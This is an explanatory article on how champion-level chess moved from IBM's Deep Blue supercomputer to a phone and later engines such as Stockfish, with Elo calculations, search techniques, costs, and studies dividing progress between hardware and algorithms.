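# The hardware and cost needed for champion-level chess, from Deep Blue to today

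## What did it take to beat the world champion in 1997?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. On 11 May 1997 an engine called Deep Blue, running on an IBM supercomputer fitted with custom chess chips, won a six-game match in New York against Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion. No computer had previously beaten a world champion in a match under tournament conditions. By 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level or above, and engines have become much stronger since.

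Champion-level chess moved from a supercomputer to a phone because machines became faster and cheaper, and because programmers got better play from the same amount of computation, which is known as algorithmic progress. Researchers disagree about how much each contributed. To estimate this, they need to know how strong Deep Blue was, how much it computed and what it cost.

### Elo ratings

A chess player's Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the players. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

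expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equally rated players have D = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. For a gap of 200 points, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76 points from 100 games. A performance rating is the rating at which a player's expected score in a single event would equal their actual score.

The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500. The best human players are rated about 2800 to 2850, and Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, counted only eleven players who had ever reached 2800. By the Elo formula, a player at champion level should score 85 to 88 percent against one rated 2500. Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue that graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon University, won a prize for grandmaster-level play in 1988, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

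### How an engine chooses a move

Engines still follow a design that the mathematician Claude Shannon outlined in 1949. The program searches a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. A move by one side is called a ply, and each position the program visits is called a node. The tree is far too big to follow to the end of the game, so the program stops at some depth and uses an evaluation function to score each position there, usually in hundredths of a pawn. The score depends mainly on material (a knight or bishop is worth a little over three pawns, a rook about five, a queen about nine), with adjustments for factors such as an exposed king or a pawn nearing promotion.

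The program then works backwards from the scores, using a method called minimax search. On its own turns it takes the highest score among the positions that can follow, and on the opponent's turns it takes the lowest. It then plays the move with the highest score.

A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves. With 35 at every step, a full search of 12 plies ends in 35^12 positions, more than three billion billion. Alpha-beta search can reach the same answer from a small part of the tree. Suppose the engine has already found a move that keeps the game level, and now considers another that leaves its queen where a pawn can take it. Once it finds that the capture works, it can reject the move without examining the opponent's other replies. In the best case, Regan explains, this reduces the work to about the square root of the full tree, here 35^6 or about 1.8 billion positions, so the engine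 can search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. The saving depends on trying good moves early. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, notes that alpha-beta saves nothing if the worst moves come first.

Even so, each further ply multiplies the work about sixfold. Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's builders, said in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* that such a program gets much of the benefit of its search in the first few seconds and may spend the last two minutes on one more ply.

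A search that stops at a fixed depth also makes crude mistakes. If the last move it examines is a queen taking a defended pawn, it counts the pawn won but not the queen lost on the next move. Engines therefore continue past the limit through captures and other forcing moves until the position settles, a step called quiescence search. Hsu cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search matched one without it that searched four plies deeper. Quiescence search increases the computation two to four times, whereas searching four more plies can increase it a thousand times.

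### The machine

Deep Blue grew out of an estimate of how fast a machine would need to be to beat the world champion. In the early 1980s the strongest chess machine was Belle, from Bell Laboratories, which played at the level of an American national master. Its designer, Ken Thompson, had played versions of Belle against each other at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu* (2005), Hsu recalled calculating as a student that Belle was about 800 points short of the world champion, so it needed four more plies and therefore about a thousand times the speed. He and his office mates did not believe that speed alone would be enough, but the speed estimate was close. Belle searched about 160,000 positions per second, and Deep Blue averaged nearly 800 times that in its match with Kasparov.

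*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes the machine as an IBM RS/6000 SP, a commercial parallel computer, with 30 processors running at 120 or 135 megahertz. Each processor controlled 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip could generate moves, search and evaluate by itself, at 2 to 2.5 million positions per second. The chip was not advanced for its day. According to the Computer History Museum's *Deep blue chip*, it had 1.5 million transistors, a quarter as many as a Pentium II, and ran at 24 megahertz.

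The search had three layers. In a 12-ply search, one processor, the master, searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. All 30 processors, including the master, searched the next four, which multiplied it by about a thousand again. The chips searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them. Software on the processors therefore controlled two thirds of the depth while visiting less than one percent of the positions.

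Most accounts, including IBM's *Deep Blue*, put the computer's speed at 200 million positions per second. The designers' figures, shown in the table, vary with the kind of position. The last column is each speed multiplied by 180 seconds.

| Deep Blue in 1997 | Positions per second | Positions in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| All chips at full speed (never reached) | about 1 billion | about 180 billion |
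| Highest sustained speed in the match | 330 million | 59 billion |
| Quiet positions | close to 200 million | 36 billion |
| Match average, searches longer than a minute | 126 million | 23 billion |
| Tactical positions | about 100 million | 18 billion |

Deep Blue normally had three minutes for a move, so the best single figure for how much it searched in that time is 23 billion positions. Hsu put the number close to 40 billion, which fits the machine's speed in quiet positions.

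The gap between the first row and the rest arises because it was hard to keep 480 chips usefully busy. Campbell and colleagues estimated from indirect evidence that the whole system was about 8 percent efficient in tactical positions and 12 percent in quiet ones, equivalent to about 38 to 58 chips running at full efficiency. The team knew that the master processor was the bottleneck. After losing to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 with an earlier 216-chip version, they more than doubled the number of chips but left the parallel search largely unchanged and spent most of their time on the evaluation function.

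That function recognized about 8,000 patterns, up from 6,400 the year before. The team set most of the values by hand, with the grandmaster Joel Benjamin playing against the machine to expose its weaknesses. The chip's circuits took the same time however many patterns they checked, whereas each new pattern slows an ordinary program and so slightly reduces how far ahead it can search.

For this reason, positions searched by Deep Blue are hard to compare with those searched by a desktop program. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose processor would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. At that rate, the match average of 126 million positions per second corresponds to 5 trillion instructions per second. Hsu's slides, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, give a range for one chip, with the low end a quarter of the high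 end, so the true equivalent could be nearer 1.3 trillion. IBM's often-quoted 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second is less than a hundredth of even that lower figure, and probably describes the host computer without its chess chips.

Grandmaster-level play needed much less hardware. Deep Thought reached that level at roughly 700,000 to 2 million positions per second, and Hsu judged that a system with one of the 1997 chips played like a strong grandmaster. Most of Deep Blue's hardware went toward gaining the last few hundred rating points. Hsu already expected that a PC with a few faster chips could beat the world champion.

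### What the search left out

A three-minute search reached an average full-width depth of 12.2 plies, meaning that up to that depth the program skipped only moves that alpha-beta had shown to be irrelevant. Searching 23 billion positions to reach 12.2 plies implies that the number of positions grew by a factor of about seven per ply, close to what alpha-beta alone can achieve.

Other programs of the time were already reducing computation with null-move pruning, in which the engine lets one side pass. If a shallower search shows that this side is still doing so well that the opponent would avoid the position, a real move would almost certainly do at least as well, so the engine can stop searching that line. The method occasionally fails, mainly in endgames where having to move is a disadvantage. Campbell and colleagues had reviewed the early research and did not find the evidence strong enough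 to build the method into hardware. They wanted to guard against simple oversights and believed they had enough raw speed to search without null-move pruning.

The chips also had no transposition table. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and a transposition table stores results so that the engine doesn't have to search that position again. Deep Blue had one only in its software layers, so the chips, which did over 99 percent of the searching, repeated work. Hsu had provided a connection for an external circuit that could have supplied both the table and null-move search, but the team ran out of time to use it.

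Deep Blue's designers used the spare speed to search forcing lines more deeply. The program extended its search where one side had only one or two good replies, and could follow such lines to about 40 plies. This reduced its full-width depth by about two plies. It is doubtful that this was the best use of the hardware. By 2001 the designers thought that pruning might have improved the search significantly. Later engines prune much more heavily, which has brought the growth of the search per ply below a factor of two.

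### What six games show

Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were draws. Deep Blue therefore scored 3.5 out of 6, or 58 percent, which by the Elo formula gives it a performance rating 58 points above Kasparov's rating.

Kasparov's official rating during the match was 2795, according to the January 1997 list from FIDE, the International Chess Federation, which was still in force in May and is reproduced in *1997 in chess*. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), written just after the match, gives 2820 instead, probably because of his recent tournament win at Linares, which the official list did not yet include. The Independent's *Chess* column also gives 2820, in what looks like the next list. Deep Blue's performance rating in the match is 2853 if Kasparov is rated 2795, and 2878 if he is rated 2820. Later studies tend to use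 about 2850 for the level of play in the match. This is close to the 2853 figure and to Kasparov's later peak rating of 2851, but it was not his rating when he lost.

The agreement is weak evidence, because one game changes the result so much. In game 2 Kasparov resigned a position that he could have drawn. If he had drawn it, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 2795. In game 6 he made an opening mistake on move seven and lost in 19 moves. Deep Blue also missed a draw in game 1, according to later analysis. A rough 95 percent interval for Deep Blue's strength, based on the spread of the six results, runs from about 160 points below Kasparov to about 350 above. IBM retired the machine after the match, so there were no further games to narrow the interval.

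Regan instead rated the moves themselves, by comparing them with the choices of Rybka 3, a much stronger later engine. On 205 moves, he rated Deep Blue at 2850, plus or minus 190, and Kasparov at 2585, plus or minus 260. Schaeffer and Plaat, however, thought at the time that Kasparov had played better but failed to convert his chances. Regan's method measures how closely moves match an engine's choices, so it may overrate another engine. It also rates the 1996 Deep Blue, which lost, above the 1997 version, which won. Still, both kinds of evidence are consistent with Deep Blue being about as strong as the champion, though neither is precise enough to distinguish a rating of 2750 from one of 2950.

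### What it cost

Neither the designers' paper on Deep Blue nor IBM's history of it gives a price. In *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later*, an article in The Journal News, Alterio (2007) wrote that the feat had cost IBM "about $5 million". She named no source and did not say how much of the sum was spent on the machine. Her wording suggests that the figure covers the whole project, including the salaries of a team that had been at IBM since 1989.

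Other sums are better documented, but none of them is the price of the hardware. The match had a prize fund of $1.1 million, including $700,000 for the winner, and Schaeffer and Plaat report IBM's estimate that it received $500 million of free publicity. Hsu remembered getting about $5,000 from his adviser to build Deep Thought, with students supplying the labour. Setting $5 million against the price of a phone compares a research project with a finished product, so the cost of the hardware alone must have fallen by less than that ratio.

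## How did champion-level chess get from a supercomputer to a phone?

Twelve years after Deep Blue's win, an engine on a phone won a tournament ahead of three grandmasters. In between, engines on commercial servers drew with the world champion and then beat him. The table lists the main cases, ending with Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers that now leads most rating lists.

| Year | Engine and machine | Positions per second | Price | Result |
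|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue, IBM supercomputer with 480 chess chips | 126 million | Machine unknown; project about $5 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz, eight-processor Compaq | 3.5 million | Unknown | Drew 4–4 with Kramnik |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz, Transtec server | 9.5 million | Unknown | Beat Kramnik 4–2 |
| 2008 | Pocket Fritz 3, handheld computer | Unknown | Software €49.99 | 8/10, performance about 2690 |
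| 2009 | Pocket Fritz 4, HTC Touch HD phone | Under 20,000 (unconfirmed) | About €849 before launch | 9.5/10, performance about 2940 |
| About 2020 | Stockfish 11, mid-priced phone | 6.3 million | 309–369, probably euros | Speed test only |
| 2026 | Stockfish 18, the fastest machines | Over 500 million | Unknown | Wins engine tournaments |

### The server matches

Vladimir Kramnik, who took the world title from Kasparov in 2000, drew a match with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. Deep Fritz was the multiprocessor version of Fritz, a program that the German company ChessBase sold to the public. *Is there any official information about that on the Internet?*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, reproduces a 2002 magazine report on the hardware, a Compaq with eight 900-megahertz processors. On this machine, Deep Fritz searched 3.5 million positions per second, a thirty-sixth of Deep Blue's average.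 Kasparov also drew two matches in 2003, against Deep Junior and another version of Fritz.

Kramnik lost 4–2 to a newer Deep Fritz in Bonn in 2006. By the Elo formula, that score puts the engine 120 points above Kramnik's rating of about 2750. Six games are again a small sample, and one of the engine's two wins came when Kramnik overlooked a mate in one. ChessBase's *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* includes a photograph of the live screen, which shows the engine searching 9.462 million positions per second, a thirteenth of Deep Blue's speed.

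An ordinary PC may have been enough for champion-level chess by 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) says engines passed the best human that year, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the list of SSDF, a Swedish association that rates engines. The best human rating was then 2851. Until 2008, the engines on that list ran on PCs with a 1.2-gigahertz Athlon processor, according to Katja Grace, quoted in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. But SSDF's ratings come from games between engines, so they are less direct evidence than a match with a champion.

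### Pocket Fritz in Buenos Aires

The Mercosur Cup in Argentina was one of the few tournaments that still admitted computers. In 2008 Pocket Fritz 3 won it with six wins and four draws, as *Pocket Fritz 3 Wins 'Human' Chess Tourney* reports. Its opponents' ratings averaged 2451, and its 80 percent score adds 241 points to that average, for a performance rating of 2692. The Chess Programming Wiki gives 2690.

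Pocket Fritz 4 entered the following August, before it went on sale. Its engine, Mark Uniacke's HIARCS 13, ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528-megahertz ARM processor. The program won nine games, drew one with the grandmaster Diego Valerga, and finished three points ahead of the field.

Sources disagree about its performance rating. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* and ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) give 2938, while Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* gives 2898. The crosstable settles where the difference comes from. The ten opponents' ratings average 2427, and the rating gap that corresponds to a score of 95 percent is

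400 × log₁₀(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 512

The sum is 2939, which matches the higher figure apart from rounding. FIDE's official conversion table uses a slightly different curve and adds 470 points for the same score, which gives 2897, within a point of the lower figure. Both sources therefore describe the same games.

The 40-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty of a ten-game result. The formula would have given 2809 if the phone had drawn one more game, and infinity if it had won all ten. If three in ten of its games were draws, an engine with a true strength of 2600 would score 9.5 or better against this field about once in forty attempts. So 2600 is a reasonable lower limit, but the result sets no useful upper limit. The phone also played no one rated above 2522. The tournament is good evidence that a phone played at grandmaster level in 2009, but concluding that it played at champion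 level requires extrapolation.

### How much slower was the phone?

Accounts of the tournament often say that Pocket Fritz 4 searched fewer than 20,000 positions per second, but that figure should be considered unconfirmed. Coding Horror repeats it without a source, and the HIARCS and ChessBase reports don't mention a speed.

A speed of 20,000 positions per second is at least possible. At 528 megahertz, it leaves about 26,000 processor cycles for each position, while Deep Fritz used about 2,000 in 2002. An engine with a more elaborate evaluation function, on a simple phone processor, could well need several times as many cycles as Deep Fritz, though thirteen times is a lot. At Deep Fritz's rate, the phone would have searched about 260,000 positions per second.

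If the phone's quoted speed is accurate, Deep Blue was at least 6,300 times as fast as the phone based on its average speed in the match, or 10,000 times as fast based on the usual figure of 200 million positions per second. Using the higher estimate of the phone's speed, the ratio is about 500.

The two machines can also be compared by instructions per second, without counting positions. Deep Blue's chips did work equivalent to between 1.3 and 5 trillion ordinary instructions per second. A processor like the phone's completes at most one instruction per cycle, or about half a billion per second. By this measure, Deep Blue had at least 2,400 to 9,500 times the phone's computing power. This is the better range to use because it doesn't depend on the unconfirmed speed.

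### How engines came to need fewer positions

The phone could not have made up such a gap by searching the way Deep Blue did. If each further ply multiplies the number of positions by b, a search of N positions reaches a depth of about log N / log b plies. The table below uses 3.6 million positions for the phone, which it would search in three minutes at 20,000 per second, and 23 billion for Deep Blue in the same time.

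| Growth per ply (b) | Depth from 3.6 million positions | Depth from 23 billion positions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.8 plies | 12.3 plies |
| 3 | 13.7 plies | 21.7 plies |
| 2 | 21.8 plies | 34.4 plies |

Each extra ply multiplied the number of positions Deep Blue searched by about seven. A phone that kept this growth factor below 3.4 would have matched Deep Blue's 12.2 plies while searching less than 1/6,000 as many positions. Faster hardware also helps more when the factor is low. Doubling the speed adds about a third of a ply at a factor of seven and a whole ply at a factor of two.

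A transposition table stores the results of earlier searches, which can save a lot of repeated work. If each side has three moves that don't interfere with one another, they can play them in 3! × 3! = 36 different orders and reach the same position, which the engine needs to search only once. The table also records the best move found. Engines search to one ply, then two, then three, and at each new depth they try the stored move first. Since alpha-beta skips the most work when good moves come early, the shallow searches usually save more work than they add.

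Null-move pruning, which Deep Blue's designers had decided against, takes little computation because the engine searches the position after the pass less deeply than it would after a real move, often by two or three plies. If each extra ply multiplies the work by six, a search two plies shallower takes a thirty-sixth of the work of searching one real move. Most positions in a full search follow a blunder, so the test often succeeds and the engine can skip searching all the real moves.

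Late move reductions, which spread among engines in the mid-2000s, similarly save work on unpromising moves. The engine ranks the moves in a position, using the transposition table and a record of which moves worked well elsewhere. It searches the first few to full depth and the rest less deeply. If one of the later moves looks better than expected, the engine searches it again to full depth.

A simplified calculation shows how much this can save. Suppose that every position has 35 legal moves and that the engine orders them perfectly. Alpha-beta must then examine all 35 moves at every other ply and a single reply at the plies between. Two further plies multiply the work by 35, which is about 5.9 per ply. Now let the engine search three moves fully and the other 32 two plies less deeply. If x is the factor by which two plies multiply the work, each reduced move costs 1/x as much as a full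 one, so

x = 3 + 32/x

The solution is x ≈ 7.35, or a factor of about 2.7 per ply. Real engines order moves imperfectly and have to repeat some searches, which raises the factor. They also combine several kinds of pruning and often reduce late moves by more than two plies, which lowers the factor.

Measured searches from the period are close to this. On the screen photographed in Bonn, Deep Fritz had reached 18 plies after 28 seconds and about 265 million positions, which means the number of positions grew by a factor of 2.9 per ply. That was an endgame position with fewer legal moves than usual, and the engine may have kept results from earlier moves. According to a later report that Thoresen quotes in *Deep Fritz vs Deep Junior match*, Deep Fritz searched 13 to 14 million positions per second on eight cores and reached 20 to 21 plies. If it took between one and three minutes per move,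 the factor was again 2.7 to 2.9.

Each of these plies is worth slightly less than one of Deep Blue's because a pruned search can miss a good move that looks bad at first. Deep Blue's full-width search avoided this risk. HIARCS is a commercial engine whose code is not public, so nobody outside the project can say which methods contributed most to its strength on the phone.

### Better evaluation

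An engine can also play better at the same depth by evaluating positions more accurately. Tests of a Deep Blue chip in early 1997 had already shown that PC programs had much room to improve in this way. A hardware bug slowed the single test chip to about the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a 180-megahertz Pentium Pro, but it still won all ten games against two of the best PC programs. Hsu calculated with about 95 percent confidence that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than those programs, and he noticed serious gaps in their evaluation of positions that his system repeatedly exploited.

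PC programmers later closed such gaps with automatic tuning. One method adjusts the weights in the evaluation function until its scores predict the results of a large collection of games. Another plays a changed version of the engine against the old one and keeps the change if the new version wins. An improvement of 2 rating points raises the expected score by only 0.3 percentage points, so confirming it takes tens of thousands of games. Stockfish's developers run these tests on computers that volunteers lend them. Hundreds of small gains can add up to a large one, but a team adjusting values by hand before a match could not practically find and test that many.

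In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. Yu Nasu had developed this type of network, called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. A neural network learns its weights from examples, so programmers don't have to decide which patterns matter. Running one fast enough is difficult, because an engine evaluates millions of positions.

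NNUE avoids this by reusing most of its calculations from one move to the next. In the first version that Stockfish used, each input stood for one piece on one square, combined with the location of a king. There were about 41,000 inputs for each side, but at most 30 were active at a time, one for each piece other than the kings. Each active input added its weights to 256 running totals. Calculating those totals from scratch for 30 pieces took 7,680 additions per side. After an ordinary move, the engine subtracted the weights for the old square and added those for the new one, which took 512 additions and subtractions per side. It recalculated a side in full only when that side's king moved. The remaining layers were small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor.

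The network still takes longer per position than the formula it replaced, but its evaluations are enough better to make up for the lost speed. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, dropped the hand-written evaluation entirely. Stockfish's developers reported that version 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at roughly the same quality. Both versions used NNUE, so the speedup came from better networks and better search after the initial switch.

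### Hsu's forecast

In 1999 Hsu expected custom hardware to bring champion-level chess to the PC. He calculated that a redesigned chip, made with a newer manufacturing process, could search about 30 million positions per second, which might be enough to beat the world champion from a desktop computer or even a laptop. With a still finer process, one chip would hold four such processors and exceed the sustained speed of the 1997 Deep Blue. He was starting a company to sell a consumer version, and thought a PC using it could win a formal match as early as 2000.

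Hsu's estimate was reasonable given the evidence he had. Deep Blue Jr., a version with several chips in a single workstation, had scored better than three to one against the grandmasters who worked on the project. Their ratings were in the high 2500s, so Hsu put Deep Blue Jr.'s above 2700.

The chip Hsu planned never reached the market. In 2006, a commercial server with ordinary processors beat the champion at about a third of the speed Hsu had planned for one chip. Jeff Atwood, who writes the blog Coding Horror, ran Fritz's benchmark on his own PCs and got 4.5 million positions per second in 2006 and 17.2 million about ten years later. By that measure, a good home computer was still seven times slower than Deep Blue almost two decades after the match, long after PC engines had overtaken the best players. Hsu was right that a PC would soon be enough, but he expected special chips to provide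 the speed, and software made most of that speed unnecessary.

### Engines in 2026

The latest release, Stockfish 19, came out in September 2026. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 rating points over Stockfish 18, which they had already described as stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. They reported that Stockfish 18 searches over 500 million positions per second on the best machines, four times Deep Blue's average.

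A phone needs far less speed than that. In *Information about SD865, Mediathek, Kirin etc*, Czub tested a vivo iQOO Z1, a mid-priced phone from about 2020, and found that Stockfish 11 searched 6.3 million positions per second on its eight cores. That is two thirds of the speed of the server that beat Kramnik. The current version of Stockfish would probably search fewer positions per second on the same phone, because it uses a neural network and version 11 does not.

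Current rating lists rank chess engines reliably, but they don't establish how many points separate Stockfish from a human champion. Engines at this level play almost only one another, so their ratings aren't firmly tied to the human scale. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that rates engines on standardized hardware, gave Stockfish 17.1, running on eight processor cores, a rating of 3792 in its May list for fast games. Taken literally, the Elo formula predicts that a player rated 2850 would score less than half a point in 100 games against it. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 for Fischer Random chess, where the starting position varies, and 3829 for Chess324, another variant. Version 19 had only just entered testing. Pohl (2026), who runs a separate list, calls his numbers "Celo", for computer Elo, to stop readers from taking them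 as human ratings.

### Prices

The HTC Touch HD was an expensive phone. Before its launch in late 2008, PhoneArena's *HTC Touch HD, Viva and 3G* reported an unconfirmed Italian price of €849 ($1,220). A reader's comment on UMPCPortal's *HTC Touch HD. How's that for the FIE?* gives a British shop's price of £495, considerably less at the exchange rates of the time. The chess program, Pocket Fritz 3, cost only another €49.99.

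Alterio's figure of $5 million for the Deep Blue project is about 4,100 times the phone's price of $1,220. That ratio overstates the fall in hardware prices, but it is still within the range for how many times more computing power Deep Blue had. A dollar spent on the phone bought 0.4 million instructions per second, and a dollar spent on Deep Blue bought the equivalent of 0.25 to 1 million. The phone was therefore cheaper than Deep Blue almost entirely because it needed less computation. This comparison understates hardware progress, because Deep Blue's custom chips were unusually efficient and the phone's price also covered a screen, a radio and a battery. A desktop PC at the same price would have had far more computing power than the phone.

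Developing Stockfish still costs money, although the engine is free to download. Its developers trained its recent networks on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela, another neural-network engine. Volunteers supply much of the computing time for testing, so the project's full cost does not appear in any single budget. Millions of people can use the result, whereas IBM's spending produced one machine that played six games in its final form.

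Playing one more game cost little even in 1997. Each of Deep Blue's chips used about one watt, so all 480 used roughly two kilowatt-hours in a four-hour game, not counting the host computer. The phone's €849 price, spread over two years of ownership, comes to about 20 cents for four hours.

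## What do decades of ratings say about the split between hardware and algorithms?

Deep Blue and the phone played only a few games, but ratings of chess programs go back to the 1950s. Two studies of these ratings seem to disagree. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimated that faster hardware supplied about half of the gain in playing strength. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that computing power explains 88 percent of the variation in strength among engines. The second paper's lead author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson, who designed Belle.

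### Fifty points a year

Grace wrote her report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that studies the risks of advanced AI. She wanted to know how fast algorithms improve, and whether they improve smoothly or in leaps, because AI progress might one day depend mainly on better algorithms. She described her survey as a collection of first glances at the evidence.

For chess, she relied mainly on rating lists. On SSDF's list, the best rating rose from 1827 at the end of 1985 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or 50 points a year. She also followed archived copies of two newer lists, CCRL and CEGT, from 2006 onward. For the decades before SSDF, she used estimates that other writers had compiled. One of those writers, L. Stephen Coles, calculated in 1994 that the best programs had gained about 40 points a year since 1960. Overall, she estimated a gain of about 50 points a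 year over four decades.

To divide this gain between hardware and software, Grace took from the literature how many Elo points an engine gains when its hardware doubles in speed, and credited software with whatever Moore's law did not explain (Hernandez and Brown, 2020, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Hernandez and Brown add that such estimates require a lot of judgment. The split depends on the number of Elo points per doubling, and any error in hardware's share changes software's by the same amount in the opposite direction.

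### What is a doubling worth?

The oldest evidence comes from Belle, which the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes as a $17,000 machine. Ken Thompson found that each extra ply added about 200 points for ratings between 1400 and 2000, and less above that. Grace cites an estimate by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that one more ply requires six times the speed, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 doublings. Below 2000, each doubling in speed therefore added about 200 / 2.6 ≈ 77 points.

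*A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) describes two experiments in which versions of Belle played each other at different search depths. In the first, published in 1982, the versions searched three to eight plies, and each played 20 games against the version that searched one ply deeper. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply over 100 games. In the second, the versions searched four to nine plies, and each played 20 games against every other. The average gain was 217 points per ply over 300 games.

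Heinz considered these matches too short to measure the differences reliably. By his formula, a score of 15 out of 20, which corresponds to a gap of 191 points, is compatible with a true gap of about 40 to 480. Pooling the 100 games of the first experiment gives a narrower range for the average gain, roughly 170 to 350 points per ply. The Belle games could not establish how quickly the gain shrinks with depth. Heinz later had the commercial engine Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 plies, and confirmed with 95 percent confidence that the gain shrinks with depth.

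If the gain of 200 points per ply had continued to hold, hardware could account for nearly all of the rise in ratings. At 77 points per doubling and one doubling every 1.5 to 2 years, ratings would rise 39 to 51 points a year. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (Prost, 2012) treats the steady rise of engine ratings as a consequence of Moore's law. Levy and Newborn had similarly argued that each ply the best programs gained from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 went with a 200-point rise in rating. Grace objected that this would leave almost no room for better software in those eleven years. For most of that period, the best programs were also already rated above 2000, where Belle's gains had been shrinking.

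Successive versions of Rybka, the leading engine of the late 2000s, show how much software alone could add to ratings. On equal hardware, CCRL rated Rybka 1.1 at 2892 and Rybka 4.1 at 3102, a difference of 210 points (Grace prints 204). Komodo CCT, the best engine in 2013 on the same number of processors, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006. Software therefore added about 37 points a year, or three quarters of the long-run rate. Grace was cautious about generalizing from these years because almost all of the gain came in a single jump in 2008.

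In the same year, SSDF replaced its test computers. The new ones had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one, and the average engine gained 120 points. Grace tried to divide these points among the three changes. She estimated from CCRL's Rybka ratings that doubling the number of processors adds 30 to 60 points, so quadrupling it would add 60 to 120. The change to 64 bits added about 30. That left between 0 and 30 points for doubling the processor speed.

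The remainder looks too small for a doubling of speed. One processor running twice as fast can do everything that two slower ones can, without the work that parallel searches waste, so doubling the speed should be worth at least as much as doubling the number of processors. It is safer to treat the upgrade as a single step. Doubling the speed and quadrupling the cores gives eight times the computation, or three doublings. Subtracting the 30 points for the 64-bit system leaves 90, or 30 per doubling. Grace also mentions a rule of thumb from chess forums that doubling the speed adds 60 points and doubling the number of processors adds 40. By that rule, SSDF's upgrade should have added 140 points, even without counting the change to 64 bits.

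With 30 to 60 points per doubling, and a doubling every 1.5 to 2 years, the contribution of hardware is

lowest: 30 points / 2 years = 15 points a year

highest: 60 points / 1.5 years = 40 points a year

Hardware therefore supplied between 30 and 80 percent of the 50 points a year. Grace called the estimates "very noisy" and wrote only that they were consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress.

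Grace studied six fields, including chess, factoring large numbers, physics simulation and machine learning. Across all six, she found that gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. Algorithms therefore supplied between a third and a half of the total gains, with chess at the upper end of that range. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this summary "with low confidence". Grace warned that progress is probably faster than usual in fields where it is easy to measure, such as chess.

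### The pause after 2008

Grace found that progress in chess had been smooth since the 1960s except in the five years before she wrote. The best rating on SSDF's list jumped from 2935 to 3238 in 2008 and was 3221 in 2012. AI Impacts later estimated that the jump equaled about four years of normal progress and found the record otherwise regular from 1984 to 2018. SSDF had introduced new computers and a new leading engine, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time. If the computers accounted for 120 points of the jump, the engine accounted for about 180. CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware, also recorded a large jump.

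The pause that followed may partly reflect how the rating lists worked. SSDF's top rating fell about as often as it rose, although the best available play should not have gotten worse while the older engines still existed. On CEGT's list, all the top engines lost about 200 points at once in 2012, probably because the method changed.

Progress resumed soon afterwards. The table shows SSDF's year-end leaders during three periods. Within each period, the leading engines all ran on the same type of computer, so the gains came from software.

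| Test computer | Period | Best rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, one core, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 2709 to 2935 | 38 |
| Intel Q6600, four cores, 2.4 GHz | 2008–2016 | 3238 to 3366 | 16 |
| AMD Ryzen 1800X, eight cores, 3.6 GHz | 2017–2021 | 3406 to 3578 | 43 |

The low figure for the middle period includes the pause. From 2012 to 2016 the best rating rose by 36 points a year. In May 2023 a version of Leela became the first program rated above 3600, with 3610 after 297 games, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). Leela runs on a graphics card, so its rating does not belong in the table. SSDF closed its list at the end of that year, but engines have continued to improve. On Pohl's list of November 2026, a development version of Stockfish from late October is rated nine points above Stockfish 19.

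Between 2001 and 2021, SSDF's best rating rose by 869 points, 526 of them while the test computer stayed the same. Unless the ratings drifted, software accounted for at least 60 percent of the rise. The true share is higher, because some of the other 343 points came from the engine Deep Rybka 3. But SSDF seldom bought new computers. Judged by cores and clock speed, its 2021 machine had 24 times the computing power of its 2001 machine, which is fewer than five doublings in 20 years. A player who replaced a PC every two years would have gained more from hardware with the same engines, so the split depends partly on whose computers a study follows.

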